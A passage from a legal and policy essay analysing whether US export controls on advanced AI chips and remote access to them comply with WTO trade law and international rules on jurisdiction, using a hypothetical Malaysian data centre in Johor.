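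The remote access rule makes that position much harder to keep, and its exemption for American recipients also puts Malaysian firms at a disadvantage at home. If a Malaysian firm and Oracle planned identical data centres in Johor for the same local customers, only the Malaysian firm would have to wait for a licence.

Malaysia could respond by checking data centres' customers itself and asking Washington to take it off the list of high-risk countries in return, though BIS has not promised to do that. If Malaysia did nothing, it would risk the penalties BIS has threatened against countries that tolerate evasion. Switching to Chinese chips would avoid American control, but Huawei can't make enough even for Chinese customers.

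Singapore, which has less land for data centres but handles much of the trade, has relied more on criminal investigations. According to Mediafax's *Compania Megaspeed, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*, Singapore's authorities have investigated Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, for possible offences involving servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, and have barred her from returning to Singapore. Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025.

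Companies further up the supply chain have reacted faster than governments. Some South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers after BIS published the November rule, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

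## Whether chip controls comply with world trade law

China challenged the US chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022, two months after BIS issued them. WTO members, including the United States, China, Taiwan and Malaysia, have accepted limits on how they may restrict each other's trade. For goods, most of these limits are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947. China's complaint (DS615) relies mainly on Article XI, which bans export restrictions, and Article I, which requires each member to treat all others equally. The United States relies on the security exception in Article XXI.

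A WTO dispute starts with talks between the governments. If the talks fail, the complaining government can ask for a panel, usually three trade specialists, to decide the case. The other government can block the first request but not the second, as Kanth explains in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026). So China could have had a panel years ago, but it has never asked for one. It has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. The Office of the US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the dispute as pending and shows nothing after an exchange of letters in early 2023.

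Judging whether the controls are legal therefore means predicting what a panel would decide. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, does this at length and finds the case "a surprisingly close call". The closeness is surprising because governments have used export controls for as long as the GATT has existed, and most assumed that trade law allowed them.

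China also makes claims under WTO agreements on investment, patents and services, and under the GATT's rules on publishing regulations. For example, it says the United States told certain chip companies to apply for licences before publishing the licence requirement. These claims matter less because the United States would answer nearly all of them with the same security defence.

### Licences as export restrictions

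Article XI forbids a member to prohibit or restrict exports to another member through quotas, export licences or "other measures", but it does not apply to duties, taxes and other charges. The drafters preferred taxes to quotas because a buyer can still get taxed goods by paying more, but cannot exceed a quota at any price.

On a plain reading, China is right on this point, because a company needs a licence to export an H200 from the United States to China. BIS can refuse the licence, and under the original controls it presumed that it would.

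The United States could reply that "export licences" means only licences that governments issue to divide up a quota. Jaffe finds some support for this in the best-known case on export restrictions, which the United States, the European Union and Japan won against China in 2014. They had complained about China's annual quotas on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China argued that it was conserving scarce resources, but the panel found that the quotas served industrial policy and favoured Chinese manufacturers. China dropped the quotas in 2015.

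China had also required exporters of these materials to have a minimum level of capital and a record of exporting. The three complainants challenged those conditions under promises China made when it joined the WTO, not under Article XI. Jaffe takes this as a hint that they thought Article XI covered only quotas. It's a weak hint, because a government with an easy claim has little reason to argue a harder one too.

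Other rulings support the opposite conclusion. A 1988 panel held that Japan had restricted exports by taking up to three months to issue licences for semiconductors. In 1999 a panel ruled against India's import licences, reasoning that any licence officials are free to refuse is inherently a restriction. Article XI uses the same words for imports and exports, so that reasoning should also apply to BIS export licences.

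If discretionary licensing itself counts as a trade restriction, China doesn't need to show that BIS usually refuses licences. This matters now that BIS considers H200 sales case by case. Al Bayan (2026), an Emirati newspaper, cites House Foreign Affairs Committee figures showing that BIS approved exports of more than 879,000 advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had applied to send more than 3.4 million. These approvals are far from a presumption of denial, but the licences are still discretionary. The H200 terms also include something close to a quota, limiting each product's sales to China to half its sales in the United States.

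The best precedent for the United States is an earlier case about Chinese raw materials. The panel objected to licences that officials could refuse for undefined reasons, but accepted that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that another GATT article permits. The United States could argue that its licences carry out restrictions permitted by the security exception. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, later set aside the panel's findings on licensing for procedural reasons, so they carry less weight than the ruling against India.

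The WTO's notification rules also support China's position. Under a 2012 decision, members must notify all their quantitative restrictions, including licences that officials can refuse, and name the WTO provision that justifies each one. The guidance lists the security exception among the possible justifications, which implies that export controls imposed for security are restrictions that need justification. Jaffe knows of no US notification of the chip controls.

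China would therefore probably succeed under Article XI for chips exported from the United States. Its case is less certain for chips that TSMC ships from Taiwan, which the United States controls through the foreign direct product rule. No panel has decided whether a member can breach Article XI by restricting exports from another territory. The article covers goods "destined for" another member and does not specify where they must be shipped from.

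### Equal treatment

Under Article I, a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give the same advantage to like goods bound for every other member. This rule, known as most-favoured-nation treatment, covers export rules and formalities as well as customs duties. A seller can generally send an H200 to Germany without a licence but needs one to send the same chip to China, so the two destinations do not appear to receive equal treatment.

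China lacks a precedent, as Jaffe found no ruling that applies Article I to security export controls. He suggests that governments may have accepted unequal controls, since Western states began coordinating theirs against the Soviet bloc in 1949, shortly after the GATT was created. He also notes that nobody invoked Article I in the rare earths case. But China's quotas limited exports to all countries, so they did not treat any destination worse than another.

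South Korea invoked Article I in 2019, after Japan stopped giving "bulk licences", which cover many shipments at once, for three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. South Korea complained that Japan still allowed bulk licences for other destinations. It also cited Article XI, even though Japan had set no quota, so South Korea evidently did not share the narrow American reading of "export licences". Japan's trade minister said the policy was consistent with WTO rules, without explaining how. South Korea withdrew the complaint in March 2023, before any panel examined it.

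Countries other than China could now complain too. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Malaysia could compare its position with Germany's, as China can. It might also be a more sympathetic complainant than China, because the United States does not claim that Malaysia's own army is the danger.

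### Who decides what security requires

Article XXI allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security ...", as long as the action falls into one of three categories. It must concern nuclear materials, concern trade in arms or in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". According to *The national security exception at the WTO*, the article separately lets members withhold sensitive information and carry out their duties under the UN Charter.

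Most of the legal argument is over the words "it considers". The United States says these words make the whole exception self-judging, so a panel can only note that a member has invoked it. In its reply to China in DS615, the United States called national security a political matter "not susceptible to review" by the WTO. It reserved the same position even when welcoming Taiwan to the talks, in a letter published by the trade representative's office.

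Governments first faced the issue in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences that discriminated against Eastern Europe. The United States said it was restricting goods that would add to "military potential". Czechoslovakia answered that practically anything could do that, and that the GATT's wording, which refers to supplying a military establishment, is much narrower. The GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, without convening a panel or deciding whether the licences would have broken Article I without the security exception. Cuba's delegate said they didn't need to decide that, because the exception overrode Article I.

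Czechoslovakia's point still holds, since BIS applied the 2022 controls to every buyer in China on the theory that civilian technology reaches the armed forces. The vote is poor evidence of what the treaty's words mean, because it took place in the first years of the Cold War, only Czechoslovakia voted for its own case, and the members gave almost no legal reasons.

No panel interpreted the exception until 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. After seizing Crimea, Russia restricted road and rail shipments from Ukraine that crossed its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia said the panel had no power to hear the case, and the United States largely agreed.

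The panel took a middle position. It left members mostly free to judge whether a measure is necessary, but said that a panel must decide whether there is a war or emergency, because otherwise the exception's listed circumstances would not limit anything. The member must also act in good faith, so the measure must be at least a plausible way of protecting the interest the member names. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more clearly the member must explain that interest. Russia met all these conditions and won. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* summarises the result as wide discretion subject to review.

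Saudi Arabia failed part of the good-faith test a year later. It had cut relations with Qatar, and a pirate broadcaster was copying a Qatari sports network's programmes on a large scale. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, which has a security exception with the same wording. The panel accepted that there was an emergency. It excused Saudi measures that kept the network from hiring Saudi lawyers, since cutting off contact with Qataris was a plausible part of the policy. It did not excuse Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute the pirates, because allowing the piracy of football broadcasts, some of them belonging to companies outside Qatar, had no plausible connection to protecting Saudis from terrorism.

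The United States then lost two sets of cases in December 2022, within days of China's complaint about chips. Four of the rulings concerned duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which the first Trump administration had justified by the need to keep a domestic industry for defence. The panels did not dispute that need. They ruled against the United States because it had acted on a general concern about military supplies and not during an "emergency in international relations", as the WTO (2022) report in China's case concludes.

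In that litigation, the United States relied on the grammar of Article XXI. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, from Norway's case, argues that the emergency clause describes when a member acts and is part of a single right to take action the member considers necessary. None of the panels accepted that this lets the member decide for itself whether an emergency exists.

The other ruling, *US – Origin Marking*, set the strictest test so far for an emergency. After China tightened its control over Hong Kong in 2020, the United States required goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China". The panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns about human rights there. But it defined an emergency as a situation of the utmost gravity, involving "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states", and found that the situation was not that serious.

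The Russia panel began with the exception, but these later panels first asked whether the measure broke an ordinary rule. A panel that followed the later ones in DS615 would have to decide whether security export controls violate Articles I and XI, a question WTO members have avoided settling since 1949.

### Whether the exception covers AI chips

The United States would have trouble showing an emergency. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their governments extended a trade truce and agreed to hold talks on AI. A panel could hardly call this a near-breakdown in relations. The Russia panel used a looser definition that included latent armed conflict and heightened tension. The United States could therefore point to Taiwan, where China held large military exercises two months before the first controls. But panels judge each situation separately, and the more recent definition is stricter.

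Jaffe thinks the military supply limb would serve the United States better. It doesn't require an emergency, and the Hong Kong panel suggested that it depends on the kind of trade, not on how grave the situation is. He draws on the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, who proposes considering how likely the goods are to reach a military establishment, how sensitive their military uses are, and whether the state invoking the exception faces military tension. Chips built to military specifications might count as implements of war. Ordinary commercial chips would not, so the United States would have to show that they were reaching the armed forces. Jaffe cites a 2024 Reuters report that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips.

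No panel has ever applied this limb of the security exception. *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) points out that every WTO dispute over the exception up to then had depended on the emergency limb, and that the United States committed itself to that limb only reluctantly in the Hong Kong case.

The wording may help less than Jaffe expects. It covers trade carried on "for the purpose of" supplying a military establishment, directly or indirectly. That easily includes a sale to a company that supplies the army, but not one to an online retailer, even if some of the chips might later end up with a military laboratory. The United States could argue that nobody can tell the two kinds of sale apart in China, but it would then have to explain its own licences. Al Bayan reports that BIS approved some chips for Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon lists as companies linked to the Chinese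 military. The Commerce Department says it applied extra security requirements and assessed each application separately.

The requirement of good faith is the other weak point. Jaffe expects the United States to meet it easily, because keeping chips out of China is an obvious way to keep them from China's army, and no panel has yet rejected a government's account of its essential security interests. That seems right for the original controls, but it is less clear for controls that officials have since used in bargaining. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding, before the November rule, that Washington would hold back new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals.

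China could argue that the United States would not have traded away a control that was essential to its security. The United States could reasonably answer that it needs the minerals for its weapons, so it was exchanging one security interest for another. A panel that requires only a plausible justification would probably accept this answer for a suspended control. Jaffe mentions the suspension of the affiliates rule but doesn't consider how it affects the good-faith argument.

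He concludes overall that the controls appear to break Articles I and XI, though the precedents conflict, and that the defence is "somewhere between likely and a close call". I would locate the main uncertainty more narrowly, in whether a panel would let the military supply limb cover a ban on civilian buyers. If so, the United States would win most of the case. Otherwise, the controls on military buyers would survive, but much of the rest would depend on whether the panel finds that an emergency exists.

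### The 25% charge on H200s

The ban in Article XI does not cover charges, so China could not use it against the 25% payment on H200 sales. According to the trade law textbook that Jaffe cites, the GATT's lack of limits on export taxes is a major reason it does so little about export restrictions. China gave up most of its export taxes when it joined the WTO, but the United States made no such promise.

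Article I covers charges. Nvidia's customers in Japan receive H200s straight from Taiwan and pay no American duty, while chips for Chinese customers have to pass through the United States for testing, where they incur a 25% duty. The difference results entirely from the destination. A panel would have to consider the tariff and the required route together to see this, because the duty formally applies to chips entering the United States, not to chips going to China.

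The administration imposed the charge as an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids export taxes, but this creates another problem under WTO law. WTO members commit to maximum import tariffs, and in the 1990s the United States committed to zero on semiconductors. Exceeding a committed rate violates Article II of the GATT, as the 25% duty on steel did. An explicit export tax would have been easier to defend under WTO law.

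The security exception also fits the charge badly. A recent ruling on American clean energy subsidies shows how a panel might reason, although it concerned the GATT's exception for public morals, which panels apply more strictly. The United States gave energy projects a tax credit, with a bonus for those that used American steel, and claimed that the bonus expressed moral objections to unfair foreign competition. *Into the Void* (Naidu 2026) explains that the panel didn't believe this because projects with foreign steel still got the basic credit and officials had defended the law in economic terms. A government that considers a chip too dangerous to sell, but allows the sale in return for a quarter of the price, invites the same doubt. The security exception would require only a plausible link between the payment and American security, but even that is hard to find.

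### Rented computing power as a service

In the Johor example, the Chinese company rents the H200s but never moves them. In trade law that looks like a service, which puts it under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995.

The GATS is a much weaker tool for China because it has no general ban on restricting exports of services. Instead, each member lists the sectors in which it opens its own market to foreign suppliers. Most members based their lists on a 1991 template that doesn't mention cloud computing but includes "computer and related services", with data processing among them. The template's age may not matter, since in a 2005 case brought by Antigua, WTO judges ruled that an old American commitment covered gambling services supplied over the internet.

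The Johor case is difficult because it involves three countries. China's commitments cover foreign companies selling to customers in China, and China isn't stopping the Malaysian owner from doing that. Malaysia's commitments cover its own market, and American commitments cover access to customers in the United States. No country has promised that a Malaysian company may sell computing power to a Chinese one without interference from the United States.

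That leaves the GATS rule on equal treatment, which applies to most services whether or not a member has listed them. Malaysia could argue that its data centres must wait for chip licences while Japanese ones don't. It would first have to persuade a panel that the United States owes this duty for services that Malaysia sells to China. That argument isn't hopeless, because the agreement's definition of trade in services includes supply from one member's territory into any other's, but no panel has considered a similar argument.

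BIS says it is regulating chips, not services, because it treats a new use for a chip as a transfer of the chip. The rule could still fall under the GATS, since WTO judges held in a 1997 dispute over bananas that a single measure can fall under both the GATS and the GATT. But BIS's position does not help China under the GATT, because Article XI protects exports, and no chip is exported when a Chinese customer logs in to H200s in Johor.

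If the Malaysian owner instead orders another 1,000 chips and the supplier needs an American licence, the licence requirement restricts trade in goods, and Malaysia can rely on Articles XI and I. The United States would defend the requirement by citing the risk that the chips would reach China, and the known smuggling cases would probably make that risk plausible. Restrictions on the rental, which BIS found hardest to regulate, are also the hardest for anyone to challenge.

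The exemption for American-owned recipients puts Malaysian firms at a disadvantage in their own country. They have no obvious claim under Article I, however, because it covers discrimination between countries, and the favoured data centres are also in Malaysia.

The GATS claim in China's existing complaint concerns restrictions on Americans who help Chinese factories make chips. China filed the complaint almost four years before the remote access rule. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, which covers Beijing's response to that rule, mentions no new step at the WTO.

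### Appeals into the void

If China asked for a panel and won, the panel would recommend that the United States bring the controls into line with the GATT, as Third World Network reports the panels did in the steel cases. The recommendation takes effect only when the WTO's members adopt the ruling, which is close to automatic because only a consensus can stop it. A government that then refused to comply could face retaliation, usually higher tariffs on its exports, up to the value of the trade it had blocked.

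But a government can appeal a panel's ruling before WTO members adopt it, and they can't adopt it while the appeal is pending. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case. It has had too few since 2019 and now has none, because appointments require consensus and the United States blocks every one. Until enough judges are appointed, any new appeal stays pending and the ruling can't take effect.

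EIN Presswire's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel* reports that in May 2026, 130 members proposed filling the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 97th time, and the United States refused again. American officials say the body made new rules that members never agreed to. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) adds that members should first consider whether a reformed system is possible. The United States objected to the new rules years before the chip dispute, so it did not disable the body to protect its chip controls, though they now benefit from that protection.

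The United States has repeatedly used appeals to keep rulings from being adopted. It appealed the steel ruling in China's case, so members have never adopted it (小林 2024, *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*). It also appealed the Hong Kong ruling, and Saudi Arabia appealed the piracy ruling. Of the rulings on the security exception described here, members have adopted only the one in the Russian case, which the defendant won.

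The clean energy case is the starkest example. The United States did not deny that its subsidies broke the rules and argued only that an exception excused them. It lost in January 2026 and appealed in February. EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports that the chair then took adoption of the ruling off the agenda. Naidu observes that a government that can block a ruling by appealing has little need for a good legal defence. She also reports that the United States wants WTO members to make the security exception fully self-judging, which would spare it from losing before a panel.

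A ruling without legal effect could still help China, because it would let other governments say that independent judges had found the controls unlawful, and later panels could borrow its reasoning. But China may have good reasons not to pursue DS615 further. China's own restrictions on gallium, germanium and rare earths would need the same security exception, and a clear victory over American chip controls would make them harder to defend. In the Russian case, China asked the panel to prevent abuse of the exception but also to respect each member's "sole discretion" over its security interests.

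The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says the dispute system still works. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the Appellate Body's paralysis. She was promoting a substitute that China, the EU, Brazil and others set up in 2020, whose members agree to send appeals to arbitrators. It applies only between governments that have joined, and the United States has not.

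Japan has joined, however, and the Netherlands takes part through the EU. Both countries restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China, partly because the United States pressed them to. China could therefore obtain a final and binding ruling against the Dutch or Japanese controls, but not against the American ones. The EU and Japan could use the same procedure against China's restrictions on minerals.

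## Whether a state may regulate foreign-made chips in foreign hands

Trade law barely applies to the rental in the Johor example. Malaysia could raise the more basic objection that the United States has no right to make rules for a Malaysian company renting out its own machines in Malaysia. International lawyers call this right jurisdiction to prescribe, a state's power to make law for particular people, property or conduct.

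A state can have the power to regulate conduct abroad even if it cannot enforce its law there. It can forbid the conduct and wait for the offender, or the offender's money, to come within its reach. The limits on such laws come mainly from customary international law, so no single agreed text sets them out, and they have no separate security exception like the one in the GATT. Security therefore matters only if it gives the state a right to regulate in the first place.

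### The accepted bases

*The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) describes the usual view that a state may legislate for conduct abroad only if customary international law permits it, as it does when the state has a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice suggested instead that a state may make such laws unless a rule forbids them. That approach would suit the United States better, but the American Law Institute's Restatement, the standard summary of US foreign relations law, also requires a genuine connection.

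Lawyers recognise a few connections as sufficient:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens on its soil, including an act that someone begins abroad and completes there.
- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere. A company normally has the nationality of the state where its founders incorporated it.
- **Effects.** A state may regulate foreign conduct that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect at home. American courts developed this basis in competition cases from 1945 onwards. It remains controversial, though a European Union court accepted a similar test in 1999.
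- **The protective principle.** A state may regulate foreigners' conduct abroad if it threatens the state's security or another vital interest. The usual examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency.
- **Universality.** Any state may legislate against piracy, slavery, genocide and a few other crimes.

Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, adds another basis for jurisdiction, the nationality of the victim, which governments use mainly against terrorism. He finds that most of the October 2022 chip controls fit these bases easily. The United States can stop chips from leaving its territory, whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List, and it can forbid American engineers to help Chinese chip factories because the engineers are its nationals. He has doubts about applying the foreign direct product rule to foreign companies abroad.

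### A chip made in Taiwan

Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese designer and ships it to China, and the United States wants to stop the sale. It can't rely on territorial jurisdiction, because nobody makes, sells or ships the chip in the United States. Some of TSMC's machines came from America, but their makers sold them long before this sale. It can't rely on nationality either, because TSMC and its customer are both foreign.

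The H200 is a partial exception because Nvidia is American. The United States can tell Nvidia where it may sell, even if the chips go straight from Taiwan to the buyer. But once a Malaysian company owns them, Nvidia's nationality no longer gives the United States authority over what that company does.

The effects basis requires a direct and substantial effect in the United States, which is hard to show for a single chip sale because any harm is several steps away. The buyer might train a model, the model might help China's armed forces, and those forces might one day threaten Americans. Dodge doubts that even a much closer link is enough. American prosecutors charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, over an alleged scheme to help Iran bring home more than $20 billion of oil and gas money. The scheme's only American connection was that banks in the United States cleared dollar payments.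 Dodge argues that clearing a payment between foreigners has no substantial effect on the country, even though the money passes through it.

The United States has traditionally held that American goods and technology remain under American law wherever they go. Voetelink rejects this as a form of nationality jurisdiction because objects, unlike people and companies, have no nationality. If a machine maker's home country had jurisdiction over every product made with the machine, a Taiwanese chip would also be subject to Dutch law because of ASML's lithography machines, and perhaps to Japanese law because of Tokyo Electron's equipment.

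Other governments do attach conditions to things they have exported. In 2023 several states needed Germany's permission before they could give Ukraine their German-built Leopard tanks. But those tanks had been exported from Germany, whose export licences for military equipment set strict conditions on passing it on, and the buyers had accepted those conditions. American rules once relied on a similar promise. The direct product rule of the early 1980s applied to goods made with American technical data if the foreign recipient had to give a written assurance about where the data and the resulting products would go. The versions that now cover advanced chips don't depend on any such promise from the manufacturer.

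### The Siberian pipeline dispute

The United States tested its claim to regulate foreign-made goods in 1982. Western European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to their own countries. President Reagan had restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, even if the equipment was not American, and to equipment that independent foreign companies had made with American technical data.

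The European Community, the EU's predecessor, protested that the measures violated its members' sovereignty and had no accepted basis in international law. It said it knew of no rule that let a state claim jurisdiction over people because they controlled goods or technology located abroad. It also had a good argument that the protective principle did not apply, because Washington had justified the extension by its foreign policy aims, not by a threat to its security. Britain went further and used a blocking law, which lets a government forbid companies to obey foreign rules.

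Because of the American rules, Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, refused to deliver equipment intended for the Soviet Union, and the buyer sued. In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered delivery. It treated Sensor as a Dutch company despite its American ownership, and held that the protective principle did not cover foreign policy interests of the kind the United States was pursuing.

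Reagan lifted the pipeline controls in November 1982, after the allies agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. The Europeans got the result they wanted, but the agreement was political and left the United States free to make the same legal claim again. Voetelink suspects that American officials learned from the dispute, since BIS has cited national security in every recent extension of the direct product rule.

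### Three readings of the protective principle

Voetelink concludes that the protective principle can in theory justify the direct product rules. The oldest rule covers goods made with inputs that the United States already controlled for national security reasons, so he considers the link to security obvious. For the Huawei rule, he relies on American fears that the company's network equipment could give the Chinese government secret access to communications, which he regards as a modern form of espionage.

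He finds the 2022 rules on chips for China harder to justify. He calls China's development of AI "a far cry" from spying and counterfeiting, but thinks it could still threaten American security because China wants its civilian technology to serve its armed forces. He lists these rules among those that are hard to reconcile with the protective principle, and he wants the US government to explain better how each one protects the country.

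His reasoning relies heavily on the justifications BIS gave when it issued the rules. That is a weak test, because an agency can cite national security whatever its motive. If officials learned in 1982 that "foreign policy" was the wrong phrase to use, the new wording alone is little evidence of whether the rules have changed in substance.

Dodge introduces the direct product rules as one of three American practices that appear to violate customary law, though in his detailed discussion he says only that they "arguably" do. He finds that none of the traditional bases for jurisdiction applies, including the protective principle. He gives no reason specific to chips, but his view of the Meng Wanzhou case suggests one. American prosecutors had charged Meng, a Huawei executive, with fraud over statements she made to a British bank in Hong Kong, and Dodge wrote that the protective principle does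 not cover bank and wire fraud. If the principle covers only certain kinds of offence, selling a chip is unlikely to be one of them.

Dodge accepts that the traditional bases of jurisdiction are only examples and that another genuine connection could be enough, but he doubts that the origin of technology is such a connection.

In a third analysis, *Out of Control* (summer 2026), Teter argues that legality depends on what the rule covers. Teter accepts the protective principle as a basis for rules limited to products with credible security uses or to a few clearly dangerous buyers. But the Entity List versions of the direct product rule are much broader, and for the firms they target, they can cover almost anything made with certain American technology, including cars and five-year-old laptops. Teter thinks these versions probably violate international law already, or soon will.

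Teter also doubts that the United States is acting in good faith. The affiliates rule would have extended the Entity List restrictions to tens of thousands more companies without individual findings, and Washington suspended it as part of a deal with China. Teter takes this as a sign that the government wanted economic leverage more than protection.

The good-faith test comes from the WTO ruling on Russia's transit restrictions, which interpreted a treaty exception, so it doesn't automatically apply to the customary law of jurisdiction. But without some such test, a state could regulate anyone in the world by claiming a threat. Teter's focus on products also leaves a gap, because ordinary goods can help a dangerous buyer, as Seagate's hard drives may have helped Huawei. However, a rule meant to weaken a company in general is much harder to compare to a law against espionage than a rule about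 chips for weapons research is.

The three scholars disagree about when the protective principle covers a foreigner's conduct. Dodge seems to require a recognised kind of offence. Voetelink thinks any conduct that endangers a vital interest can be enough, and that the list of such interests is open. Teter agrees that the principle can cover trade, but only if the goods or the buyer is dangerous. Evidence that Chinese military bodies use American chips could therefore decide a case under Voetelink's or Teter's approach, but a judge who followed Dodge might never consider it.

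The Restatement's wording and the purpose of the principle both support the narrower view. The Restatement refers to foreign conduct "directed against the security" of the state, and a factory that fills a commercial order is not directing anything against the United States. As for the purpose, Voetelink explains that a country may have no law against acts on its territory that harm only another state, so the injured state needs to be able to pass its own. But Malaysia regards data centres as a legitimate industry, as no government regards counterfeiting dollars, so applying the principle to data centres there would override Malaysia's policy, not just fill a gap in its law. The American case is much stronger if the seller knows that the chips are going to a military laboratory.

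Other governments' reactions could change the law, because custom develops from what states do and accept. Dodge noted in 2023 that China had protested against the chip rules but Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not. If that continued, the origin of technology might become an accepted basis for export controls. Voetelink warns that people could easily mistake the silence for consent. The United States has often given allies little reason to complain, for example by exempting countries with similar controls from its 2022 direct product rules on Russia. The Dutch government's objection to the extraterritorial parts of the MATCH Act in 2026 suggests that allies had not accepted the general principle.

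### Rented chips in Johor

All three scholars wrote before the remote access rule of November 2026. That rule raises a harder question than the sale of a chip because it covers a foreign company's service to a foreign customer, even on chips the company already owns. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had advised in a January 2009 opinion that such services were outside its rules, and it reaffirmed that opinion in 2014.

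The possible grounds for American jurisdiction over the rental in the Johor example are:

| Basis | Connection with the United States | Does it support the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Nvidia designed the chips there, but the rental takes place in Malaysia and China | No |
| Nationality | Nvidia is American, but the owner and customer are not | Only for Nvidia's own sales |
| Effects | A model trained on the chips might later be used against the United States | Probably not, because the effect is too indirect |
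| Nationality of the victim | No American victim | No |
| Protective principle | The same possible use, treated as a threat to American security | Disputed |
| Universality | Renting out computers is not an international crime | No |

If an American company ran the data centre itself, the United States could regulate the company as a US national. If the company used a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia, the United States would have to argue that the subsidiary shares its owner's nationality. The Dutch court rejected that argument in Sensor's case, and Voetelink says international law does not generally accept it.

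The American case for regulating chips in the Malaysian-owned data centre therefore rests on the protective principle. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the kind of explanation Voetelink asks for, saying that large amounts of computing power could help hostile states develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks, disrupt other countries' systems and spread disinformation. The rule's compute threshold and its exemption for recommender systems make this explanation more credible. But BIS also says the rule protects American "foreign policy interests", and that justification failed in 1982.

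Other parts of American policy are harder to explain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is willing to consider allowing sales of some of the same chips to China, though it can reasonably reply that it reviews rentals case by case too, and that a licence lets it set conditions. It has no comparable answer for why the rule does not cover rentals in Virginia, where the danger would be at least as great and American jurisdiction would be beyond doubt.

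The remote access rule does better under Teter's test. Teter gives the existing direct product rule for advanced computing as an example of a rule limited to sensitive products, and the remote access rule covers the same sort of chips. There is also less evidence that Washington wants to trade this rule away, since BIS issued it just before a summit. The weak point would be the rule's treatment of customers, because BIS assumes that any company headquartered in China poses the risk, even one that has never dealt with the armed forces.

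On Dodge's approach, the rule looks harder to justify than the direct product rules he criticised, which at least applied to someone exporting a product. Here the owner provides a service using a machine that stays where it is, and the only American connection is the machine's origin.

The date of purchase also matters. If a Malaysian company buys chips in 2027 on terms that restrict later rentals, the United States can argue that the company consented, much as the buyers of German tanks did. A company that bought its chips in 2024 may have accepted no such terms, and BIS's published advice suggested that it needed no licence to rent them out. The protective principle doesn't depend on consent, so it could cover these older chips too, but the United States would have little else to rely on for them.

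### Why courts rarely decide

No international court is likely to settle these questions. Malaysia could ask the International Court of Justice to find that the United States had infringed its sovereignty, but the court would need American consent to hear the case. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it there. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, which would not be binding. WTO panels decide only claims under trade agreements.

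American courts also offer little help to those challenging the controls. A foreign government can't sue the United States there unless the United States consents. Companies can sue, but Teter considers their chances poor. American judges normally presume that a statute applies only inside the country, but that presumption doesn't help the companies much because Congress clearly meant the export control laws to apply abroad.

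A better argument is that BIS has exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The Export Control Reform Act covers "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and American courts try to read statutes consistently with international law, so a company could argue that the act excludes items over which international law gives the United States no authority. But judges seldom overrule the government on national security. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend a Chinese textile company's place on the Entity List while its lawsuit continued, and read BIS's powers broadly.

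A Malaysian court might face the question indirectly, as the Dutch court did. If the owner of the data centre in Johor cut off its Chinese customer, the customer could sue for breach of contract, and the owner would have to show that American law excused the breach. But a careful owner will have added a clause that lets it stop the service to comply with export controls, so the judge would only have to interpret the contract.

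Most companies will obey long before a dispute reaches court, because they need more American chips. If foreign companies are involved in evading the rule, BIS has said it may add them to the Entity List or temporarily cut off their supplies. These penalties have a firmer legal basis than the rule, at least for goods shipped from the United States. Dodge cites a study of American sanctions by the legal scholars Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert, who point out that international law gives foreigners no right of access to the American market.

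So even if the United States had no jurisdiction over the rental in Johor, it could still forbid Nvidia from selling more chips to the data centre's owner. The owner would then have to choose between keeping its Chinese customer and buying more chips from Nvidia.

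## Whether withholding computing power can be unlawful coercion

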